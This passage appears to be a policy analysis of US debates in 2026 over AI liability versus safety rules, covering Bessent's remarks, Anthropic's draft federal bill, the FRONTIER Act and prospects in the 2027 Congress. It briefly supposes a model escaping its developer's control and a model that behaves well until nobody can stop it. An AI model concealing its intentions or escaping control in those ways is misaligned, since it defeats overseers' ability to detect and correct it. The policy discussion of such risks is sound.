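The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety would be that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (FedScoop, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

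The emphasis has changed since March, when the White House sent Congress its recommendations for AI legislation. *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* (treeofwoe, 2026) quotes the child safety section, where the White House warned Congress against "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation.

Weil also wants to rely mainly on liability, but he wants to change the law first. The administration relies on existing law, under which a victim like Hugging Face may be unable to recover its financial losses and prosecutors may be unable to prove intent. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak. On 9 October, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It did not specify what would happen if they failed to, and developers can hardly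 respond to a penalty without knowing its size or likelihood.

Bessent also accused the AI companies of asking for an exemption from liability. FedScoop points to two possible grounds. The first is that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. That request seems to be about antitrust law and would not stop victims from suing. The second is OpenAI's support for the Illinois shield, which fits the accusation much better.

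Anthropic opposed that shield but has focused its own efforts on safety rules. In October 2026, it confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to test their models, report serious incidents and accept regular reviews by outside evaluators. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to block a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

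Such a power would help with the catastrophes that liability deters least. But the government would need evidence of a near-term risk, and a model that behaves well until nobody can stop it would provide very little. The draft would also override some state laws. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* quotes a post by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who calls the proposal "pretty reasonable" and weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

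### Prospects in the Congress of 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. They will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill the old Congress has not passed by then lapses, and a member of the new Congress has to reintroduce it. Durbin is retiring, so the AI LEAD Act will need another Democrat to sponsor it. Hawley and Murphy remain in the Senate.

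Democrats are preparing bills on testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which cites Reuters. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans to agree. Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber. Democrats are 31 votes short of that in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

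The president may be more likely to sign a liability bill than a licensing bill, because his officials have praised liability and Hawley could win some Republican support. But those officials have praised existing law and might see no need for a new one. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for agreement between the parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

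Congress may also combine safety rules with liability in a single bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that in September senators were negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If the override covered tort claims, the new duty could replace state negligence law instead of adding to it, and victims might have fewer ways to sue.

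The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would require audits, safety assessments and incident reports, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That month, Obernolte and Trahan released a broader draft, which Hendrix (2026) examines in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, while keeping state laws that apply to everyone, which would probably include ordinary tort law. Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte.

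Lau and colleagues think the states may act sooner than Congress. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and they gained full control of six more state governments. One large state could have a wide effect, because a developer normally trains one model for the whole country. If California made developers strictly liable for injuries to its residents, a developer would have to make its model safer for everyone or keep it out of the state.
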